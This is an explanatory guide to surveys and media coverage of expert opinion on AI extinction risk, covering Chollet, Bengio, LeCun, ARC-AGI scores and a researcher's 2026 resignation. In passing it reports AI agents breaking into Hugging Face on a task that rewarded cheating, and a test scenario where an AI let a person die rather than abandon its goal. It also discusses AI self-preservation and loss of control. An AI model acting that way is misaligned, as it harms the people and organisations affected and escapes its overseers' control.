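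Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The three specific extinction questions did not contain that assumption, and their median answers were no lower. Grace responds to the wider charge of framing by noting that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Dietterich's more basic objection is that few respondents were performing "a careful risk analysis". Grace does not claim that they were, but argues that their guesses are still informative because they disprove a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

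Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that junior people were more likely to respond because they get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the answers. Mitchell also pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics, so the results describe only people who publish at technical venues. The team has no data on how researchers outside those venues would have answered.

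The general concern is selection bias, which arises when the people in a sample differ from those it is meant to represent. In the invented example, if the two experts who answered zero had not responded, the median would have risen from 5% to 7.5% and the mean from 16.3% to 20.4%. In a real survey, Dietterich is missing from the results because of his opinion of the questions.

Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Enthusiasts for AI safety therefore can't be the source of that number. But since researchers who had barely thought about the question gave the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be a conventional way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

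Some critics also distrust AI Impacts because it has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace answers that such funding has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. This addresses the concern about deliberate bias, but funders can also influence research by choosing people who already find a question important.

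### How the answer depends on who is asked

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, all attending a summit on the subject, estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. A headline attributing the 25% to "AI experts" would report a risk five times as high as one based on the 2023 survey.

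The 25% figure can't be taken as the opinion of AI researchers in general. People who already worry about AI are more likely to work on its safety, and the organisers invited people to the summit because of their work on such risks, then published answers only from those who agreed. The figure is still worth knowing because these people work on the risks, but a reporter should say who gave it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on existential risk at Harvard was even more worried, with a median estimate between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken.

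Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, are at the other extreme. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 forecasters and subject specialists.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
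| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes, since disempowerment can happen without extinction. The same tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity at 12%, four times their figure for extinction. But the superforecasters and the AI experts differed by a factor of eight even on an identical question.

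*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate. The comparison therefore gives no reason to favor either the 0.38% or the 3% estimate.

### Why experts disagree

In Field's survey of 111 experts, opinions clustered into two outlooks. Some experts regard AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. If they are right, the problem is mostly one of careful engineering. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive for self-preservation, in which case people may not be able to switch it off.

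Experts familiar with AI safety research were less likely to see AI as a tool. Of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Many experts knew little about even the basic ideas. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, and only 8% knew much about "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

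The survey results give limited support to Field's view that sceptics have not encountered the arguments. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means the two measures share about 5% of their variation. Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, three warning about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings would probably have had more effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

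According to the study's abstract, 21% of experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and many others had heard of it without knowing much about it. A journalist who read only the abstract could wrongly report that four in five AI experts have never heard of a basic safety idea.

Of the experts surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have held both views, since the two figures add up to 120%.

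### What counts as a catastrophe

More recent surveys also cover catastrophes well short of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers over several rounds. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks.

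The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, announced that experts saw at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 5 years". IDM reported this under the headline *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. In the study, a harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The term therefore covers more than the mass death many readers will picture.

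A financial loss can reach that threshold without anyone dying. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion. Not all of that crime involves AI, so the comparison only illustrates how large $100 billion is. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that $100 billion and a million deaths may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Their percentages are means, so a few very worried panellists can raise them.

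The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel has a stricter definition, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would be more than 800 million people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports what the median expert thought in May and June 2026, for two different speeds of progress:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
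|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Slow progress means that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is at most 1%, whereas the Delphi panel gave 10% or more for most of its risks over nearly the same period. Much of this gap must come from how each study defined a catastrophe, though the experts on the two panels may well differ in temperament too.

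Each figure in the table is conditional, so none is an expert's overall estimate of the risk. A headline announcing a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity this century would overstate that estimate by leaving out the condition of rapid progress, and critics who quoted the 2% without its condition would understate it.

Experts may also underestimate how fast AI will progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's predictions of the longest software task AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If progress keeps exceeding the forecasts, the column for rapid progress deserves more attention. The panel also answered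 before the July attack on Hugging Face, so its estimates don't reflect what experts learned from that summer's incidents.

### Experts and the public

Two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, allow a direct comparison between experts and other Americans. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts between August and October 2024. They drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 conferences on business, policy and ethics as well as technical research.

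| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% |

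Experts were far more hopeful than the public about AI in general, but about as worried about false information, bias and weak regulation. They were more pessimistic than the public about jobs for truck drivers, with 62% of experts expecting fewer of these jobs, compared with 33% of the public.

The experts' views also differed by gender and workplace. While 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, only 36% of women did. Six in ten experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. A reporter who interviews only men at technology companies will therefore tend to hear more optimistic views than one who interviews only women at universities. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert answers because nobody has reliable figures for the make-up of the field, so even the overall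 percentages describe only those who replied.

Pew's report has no heading on extinction, so its results can't show whether the public fears it more than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute came closer by asking about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70%, and the median member of the public at 35%. Even if alarming news has led people to expect AI disasters, they expect this kind less than experts do.

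In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 42% of the public and 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. Pew had earlier found that 17% of the public were optimistic, but the two organisations recruited different people in different ways, so the gap could reflect a change in opinion, the different samples, or both.

### Where experts agree

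Experts in these surveys come closest to consensus on what people should do. In the 2023 survey, 70% of researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Experts also widely agree that AI-made misinformation is a serious problem.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which is not a poll, ruled out loss of control for today's systems but not for future ones. Saeri and colleagues note that the report series lists catastrophic loss of control as a threat.

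Experts do not agree on how likely an existential catastrophe is. Survey medians range from below 1% to 25%, and well-known researchers' personal estimates vary even more. Majorities do not always fall on the same side either. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists that Grace and colleagues describe, 36% accepted and 64% rejected the statement that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A year later, 58% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The two results are compatible, since people can disagree about whether a 5% chance makes something "plausible", but news reports based on them would have opposite headlines.

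In these surveys, many AI researchers see a small but real chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, though their estimates differ enormously. Most of them still expect AI to do more good than harm. A news story would therefore be inaccurate if it said that experts think AI will destroy humanity, or that they dismiss the risk of extinction.

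## François Chollet and other named experts in public discussion

Most readers learn what experts think from a handful of people whom journalists quote often, usually with a short label such as "skeptic" or "godfather", rather than from expert surveys. François Chollet is a good example of what such labels leave out. He created Keras, which the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Keras, Deep Learning, and the Progress of AI* describes as a free library for fast experiments with neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. He also devised the ARC-AGI tests, puzzles that people can solve but AI systems long could not, and co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that runs them.

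Chollet has argued about how current AI works, when general AI will arrive and how dangerous it would be. His answer to one question does not imply his answers to the others. A person can think that today's models learn poorly but expect better ones within a few years, or expect general AI to take decades and still think it will be deadly.

### The 2017 essay on intelligence explosion

Chollet's *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) disputes a scenario behind many predictions of catastrophe. In that scenario, an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and machines soon become far more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and coined the term "seed AI" for the first machine in this chain, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A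 reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet's essay starts from the premise that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He argued that a human mind is specialised in being human, much as an octopus's is in being an octopus. Yudkowsky replied that the theorem counts every conceivable world equally, including worlds without any patterns, where learning would be useless. He argued that the real world has patterns, and that some methods can learn more of them than others.

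His example was a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance does well with one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession does well with many, because it learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss this chance of being heads:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two-thirds. A person is more general and would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while the rule would keep giving each about 50%. *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the same objection, that it hardly matters that a superintelligent machine would be helpless in a purely random universe. This defeats the appeal to the no free lunch theorem but leaves open how much more general than a human a machine could become.

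Chollet's next premise is that a mind depends on its body and surroundings. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that a clever person raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, in his view, just as a faster conveyor belt does not speed up a whole factory. Yudkowsky accepted that any mind needs some experience but saw no reason why it should need much. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. The example has limits, because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play many games quickly, while nobody can simulate a company or a medical trial so faithfully.

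Chollet also argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with extremely high IQs would "take over the world", but they do not. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between them are little evidence of what another design could do. By Chollet's reasoning, an observer who knew only chimpanzees could conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon because chimpanzees don't build rockets.

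The fourth premise concerns who builds intelligent machines. Billions of human brains have existed, and none has designed a greater intelligence on its own. Chollet thought that civilisation would eventually do so through the work of countless people, but that the resulting AI would be no better than one person at designing its successor alone. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could have a larger and faster brain, and would not have to relearn everything from scratch as each new person does. He guessed that if researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI might advance only 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for experiments. The disagreement depends on how much of AI research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments, which nobody could settle by argument in 2017.

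Chollet's last premise is that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Factory robots help make better factory robots, and scientists build on earlier science, but each process meets bottlenecks. Researchers need longer training as knowledge accumulates. Chollet judged that science had therefore advanced at a roughly steady pace. Yudkowsky cited the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample, although he broadly agreed about the pace of recent science, which he blamed on bureaucracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, disagreed with Chollet more firmly. He thought science had been speeding up because each discovery supplies tools for the next, as when computer simulations help physicists.

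Even if every premise held, the essay would show only that AI improves gradually, which would give people more time to respond to a danger but would not remove it. Barak agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives anyone great influence, and he disliked talk of computers as a new species. He still saw "a nontrivial chance of creating a technology that may eventually destroy us", because people were already deploying systems whose behaviour they could not fully predict.

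Mind Matters (2018), a website on natural and artificial intelligence, lost this distinction when it cited the essay. It quoted the passage about billions of brains and continued with "If we cannot design an intelligence", which turns a claim about one person working alone into a claim about humanity. Chollet had written that "it is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI". A reader who knew him only from Mind Matters could easily have thought that he ruled out superhuman AI.

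### Manipulation as the greater worry

In 2018 Chollet published another essay, *What worries me about AI*. He was concerned about how companies and governments would use the technology to control what people see. A social network has extensive data on each user's opinions and can record how that user reacts to each item. Its software can therefore learn which items change a particular person's views, and show more of them. Chollet expected that software might eventually write such material for one individual. According to Mind Matters' *AI Social Media Could Totally Manipulate You* (2018), he stressed that politically controlling a population this way would not necessarily require very advanced AI.

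François Chollet argued that people are easy to manipulate. *Understanding Persuasion in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* quotes one of his examples, "identity reinforcement", a trick as old as advertising that associates an opinion with a group the target already belongs to. His essay argues that an AI-controlled feed could manipulate people, but it does not establish how strongly real feeds change political opinions.

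The reception differed greatly from that of the first essay. *Algorithms at your service, not you at theirs* described Chollet, who then worked at Google, as having an "Oppenheimer moment", an insider's realisation that the public needed to know about a danger. He had also written a widely read series of posts about Facebook, warning that a company that chooses your news is "in effect, in control of your political beliefs and your worldview". Nautilus paired this warning with the view of Fil Menczer, an informatics professor at Indiana University, that search engines such as Google weren't entirely innocent either. That was a fair addition, since Chollet was criticising his employer's competitor.

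Within about a year, Chollet had appeared both as a scientist who calmed fears of AI and as one who raised them, though he had not changed his mind. The label "skeptic" describes only his view of a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, which he thought less likely than a slow takeover of public opinion by AI's owners.

### "Doomers" and retirement savings

Chollet spoke most dismissively about extinction in 2023. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* combined his remarks with those of Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. Chollet said he sometimes heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 to 20 years. Others had stopped because they expected AI to bring limitless abundance. He called both groups "eschatological cults", likening them to religious movements preoccupied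 with the end of the world, and said there was no need to worry about a takeover like that of Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

Chollet had criticised people who expected paradise along with people who expected extinction, but the headline mentioned only the second group. A headline covering both would have made it harder to use him as a spokesman for AI enthusiasts.

LeCun was reacting to posts from the online chat group of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. One person described "months of grief", and another had trouble sleeping and eating. The posts are good evidence that some people suffer, but a handful from a campaign's own members cannot show how common this is. The suffering is also not evidence against the predictions of doom, and LeCun himself said that a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because it causes fear. He objected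 that such predictions leave most people feeling helpless, when fear could instead lead them to look for solutions.

### The 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Chollet explained why he doubted that larger language models would lead to general intelligence. He said a model may become skilled at many tasks by storing patterns from its training data, but he defined general intelligence as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data. He argued that the world keeps changing, so no company can train a model in advance on everything it will encounter.

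Patel asked why it matters whether a model does a job by memory or by reasoning, as long as it can do the job. Chollet conceded that memorisation could "potentially" automate most of today's jobs, provided that the work did not change much. This is a surprising concession from a supposed skeptic, because it means that mass unemployment could arrive without general AI. When Patel asked whether the best models would soon master the ARC puzzles, Chollet called it an empirical question. He expected success to require combining neural networks with program search, in which software tries many small programs until one fits the examples.

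Chollet also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards general AI by five to ten years, partly because the leading companies had stopped publishing their research. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) used the remark as its headline and presented it as a criticism of overindulgence in language models. By then the remark was more than two years old, and OpenAI's newest model had just mastered Chollet's hardest test. Chollet also assumed that general AI was worth reaching sooner, which most readers would not expect from someone opposed to the hype.

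In 2025 Chollet did shorten his estimate of how long general AI would take. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he saw the field moving from ever-larger models towards systems that adapt to new problems and develop their own solutions. He could therefore believe both that simple scaling had run its course and that general AI was closer than he had thought. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk later that year, Chollet (2025) repeated that "large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Quoted alone, his remark sounds like a claim that AI had stalled.

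### What the ARC-AGI scores show

In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses simple video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) is the source of the o3 scores below. Most of the other scores come from ARC Prize, including the November results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The July score appears in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article subtitled "AI Could Do Anything, Then It Met ARC-AGI-3".

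| Test | Date | Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best frontier models | Under 1% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

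The two set-ups differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. Neither score is definitive, since the standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fairer, while the adapted one is closer to how a company would run its own product.

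The software around a model can matter as much as the model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30% to 100% by placing it in a different agent system. A headline that credits such a score to the model alone omits the agent system's contribution.

One part of Chollet's description of current AI soon became outdated. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, he said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that models were "lost" in the games because they relied on memorisation and retrieval, whereas "a human is never lost". Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra completed 96% of the levels in fewer actions than the median person tested.

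Chollet was more accurate about what a solution would involve. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system for the ARC Prize contest in which several agents write small programs, test them on the puzzles and revise the results. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. This resembles the combination of neural networks and program search that Chollet had recommended. But a language model writes the programs, so people who had expected language models to succeed can also cite the result as support. If Chollet counted every success by a language model as program search, no such success could prove him wrong.

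People on both sides claimed more than the scores could support. *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the July result "scandalous" and treated it as revealing a limit of an otherwise impressive model. That reading was reasonable at the time, but it lasted about two months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then announced that the new model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", giving the adapted figure without the 62.7%. The trade journalist Buntz (2026) put both results in a headline, with the 62.7% first.

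On September 6, three days after ARC Prize published the scores, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A few minutes of play in a simple game tests only a small part of that ability.

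Chollet had made this point before the models succeeded. In January 2025, after o3's high score on the first ARC test, Willison quoted him as saying that a pass shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" (some ability to handle the unfamiliar) but "says rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence. In March 2026 he said that even a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not mean human level, because people build far more complex models of the world and keep learning for decades. Critics can fairly say that he underestimated the speed of progress, but not that he added this qualification only after the models succeeded.

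By December, contest entrants had also caught up on the second test, ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% and that the winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Anyone can download the winning systems and run them offline, so the ability is not confined to a few frontier labs.

None of these scores measures how dangerous AI is, so a low score does not show that a model is harmless. In the same month that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in required hacking skill and a task that rewarded cheating, and neither depends on playing unfamiliar video games well. High scores do not show that a model will pursue harmful aims, but they weaken one reason for reassurance, because a system that adapts quickly to unfamiliar situations would be harder to contain than one that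 can only repeat what it has learned. Anyone who cited low scores as a reason not to worry should therefore be somewhat more worried by high ones.

The scores also neither support nor weaken the 2017 argument, because solving a puzzle is a different task from designing a better AI. Patel's own views show how separate these questions can be. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says he has spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result, which is close to what Chollet told him in 2024. Patel still expects superintelligence by 2030, through AI that improves AI.

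### Three "godfathers"

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Journalists call all three "godfathers" of AI, whatever their views on AI danger. In May 2026, Fortune ran *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction*, about Bengio, and Axios ran *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, about LeCun, who considers extinction fears wrong. A reader who saw only one of these would have thought the field's founders were frightened or unconcerned, depending on the headline.

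The label is accurate about their achievements, but it also suggests that inventing a technology makes someone an authority on its consequences. These three know the same mathematics and have the same prize, yet they disagree, which is strong evidence against that idea. Rankings do not resolve the disagreement either. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* presents Bengio's standing as a reason to take his warning seriously. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, introduces Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer at Berkeley, as the "most influential computer scientist" according to the journal *Science*. Jordan regards "superintelligence" as a science-fiction term and thinks it is very harmful for such talk to dominate public discussion.

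Hinton is best known for estimating a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. In September 2026 Axios cited that estimate along with Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's phrase could also cover outcomes other than extinction, so the figures do not measure the same thing. Axios explained that such figures can express uncertainty but left out Hinton's remark that they are wild guesses, and this omission makes a Nobel laureate's estimate look like a measurement.

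Besides warning about AI, Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, a non-profit laboratory with $30 million in donations, to build AI that makes predictions about the world but cannot take actions of its own. The Next Web reports his view that major risks could appear within five to ten years, and that even a small chance of extinction is unacceptable. The article's headline, that AI "could" make humanity extinct within a decade, fairly reflects the possibility he raised but leaves out that the chance might be small.

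That article also relied on an old interview. It said Bengio had "renewed" his warning, but the interview came from *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2025, and Fortune had republished it the week the article appeared. Bengio had cited experiments in which an AI let a person die rather than give up its assigned goal. He probably meant Anthropic's scenario with the cancelled emergency alert. The Next Web did not mention that the scenario's designers called it "extremely contrived". The old interview did not misrepresent Bengio, who was still telling CBS News in November 2026, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that society was not ready. But recycled quotations can make one person's steady opinion look like growing alarm, just as Chollet's old remark could make him appear to be responding to the latest model.

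In May 2026, LeCun advised people to ignore the heads of AI companies because, he said, they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful. He told young people to go to college and called the idea that AI would eliminate 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He also said that some high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would cause human extinction, though the article reporting his remarks gives no figures.

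LeCun's warning about vested interests is sound, and it applies to him as well. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is trying to build an alternative to the systems he calls "still not very good at reasoning". Axios mentioned the company but did not point out his interest. LeCun also said that the effect of AI on work was a question for economists, but then gave his own forecast. His view of the systems' reasoning looked dated by September, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had helped to solve long-standing open problems. Better reasoning does not by itself show that his forecast about jobs was wrong.

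### False balance in both directions

False balance usually means giving a fringe opinion the same weight as a well-supported one. In coverage of extinction, it can exaggerate or understate the danger, depending on which opinion gets the extra weight. If a television debate pairs someone who is 99% sure of extinction with someone who thinks the chance is zero, viewers may conclude that experts are evenly split between those views. The survey medians, from under 1% to 25%, show that many experts hold neither view, so the format makes both extremes look more common than they are.

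Taking a position midway between experts is no better. Axios ended its article on LeCun by suggesting that the truth about doom and hype might lie "somewhere in the middle". But LeCun had spoken about extinction, employment, education and the abilities of current models, and the evidence on each is different, so no single middle position covers them all. He could be right about college and wrong about reasoning. The middle also depends on which views are being compared, so a reporter can move it by inviting a more extreme guest.

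One-sided reporting also distorts coverage. The September article in Axios quoted or cited Hinton, Musk, Amodei and three past or present employees of AI companies, all of them worried. That choice was defensible in a story about what people inside the field believe, and the article made clear that such views were not new. But LeCun, Jordan and Chollet are inside the field too, and readers would not have learned from the article that prominent researchers reject the prediction. An article that quoted only these three would mislead readers in the opposite direction.

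Balance is the wrong aim on some questions. Reporters do not need a second opinion on whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because both companies agree that they did. Nor should reporters treat general worry about AI-made misinformation as a minority concern, since most experts share it. Experts' estimates of extinction risk do vary, and a useful story would explain why.

Presenting François Chollet and Yoshua Bengio simply as opponents would not adequately describe their views. Chollet's best-known argument is that AI will not improve itself explosively. Bengio's is that highly intelligent systems may acquire a goal of preserving themselves and compete with people. Both could be right, because a machine does not have to become intelligent overnight to have dangerous goals. Both also worry about manipulation, which a debate between a "skeptic" and a "godfather" would probably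 never cover. Bengio fears that AI could manipulate people for its own ends, and Chollet has warned since 2018 that companies and governments could use it to do the same.

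## The Coxon resignation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the AI industry, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years helping to train new models, mostly at OpenAI, and he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts became the most widely viewed warning about AI so far. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the first post at 169 million views by September 13.

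### What Coxon knew and what he predicted

Some of Coxon's claims were testimony about people he had worked with, and others were forecasts.

| Claim | Basis | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | What he heard from colleagues | Several colleagues agreed in public |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | What he heard from colleagues | One colleague wrote that senior staff tend to worry more |
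| Neither company "is acting responsibly" | His judgement of the race between them | Anthropic's chief executive also warned of a "race to the bottom" |
| AI systems will soon "hack anything" and "acquire real power" | Forecast | Experts disagree |
| Events could slip out of human control by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Experts disagree |

The last claim comes from Coxon's interview with *The Wall Street Journal*, which Crowdfund Insider summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*. Coxon also told the *Journal* that people inside the labs now commonly used phrases such as "crunch time" and "endgame".

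Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, wrote that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. Coxon also said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He therefore criticizes Anthropic for taking part in the race rather than for any particular lapse.

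He had also been there only four months by his own account, though TechSpot (2026) dated his arrival to July, which would make it about two. According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects such as GPT-4o. He was therefore best placed to report what people at OpenAI believed.

### How the story changed as it spread

*The Wall Street Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared. The Associated Press followed with a report that was milder than the thread. MPR News ran it as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which reported Coxon's warning that "some" people working on AI believed it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade. Coxon had written "the people building AI", without "some", and "kill us all". Adding "some" was sensible,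 since he could not speak for everyone in the industry, but replacing "kill us all" weakened what he had written. Fortune (2026) printed the AP's sentence a day later.

The Associated Press also wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so nobody outside the company knows how many people saw the posts.

The Washington Times (2026) misreported Coxon as saying that "the technology" was gambling with our lives. He had accused two companies of this, so the error turned his complaint about people's decisions into a claim about a machine.

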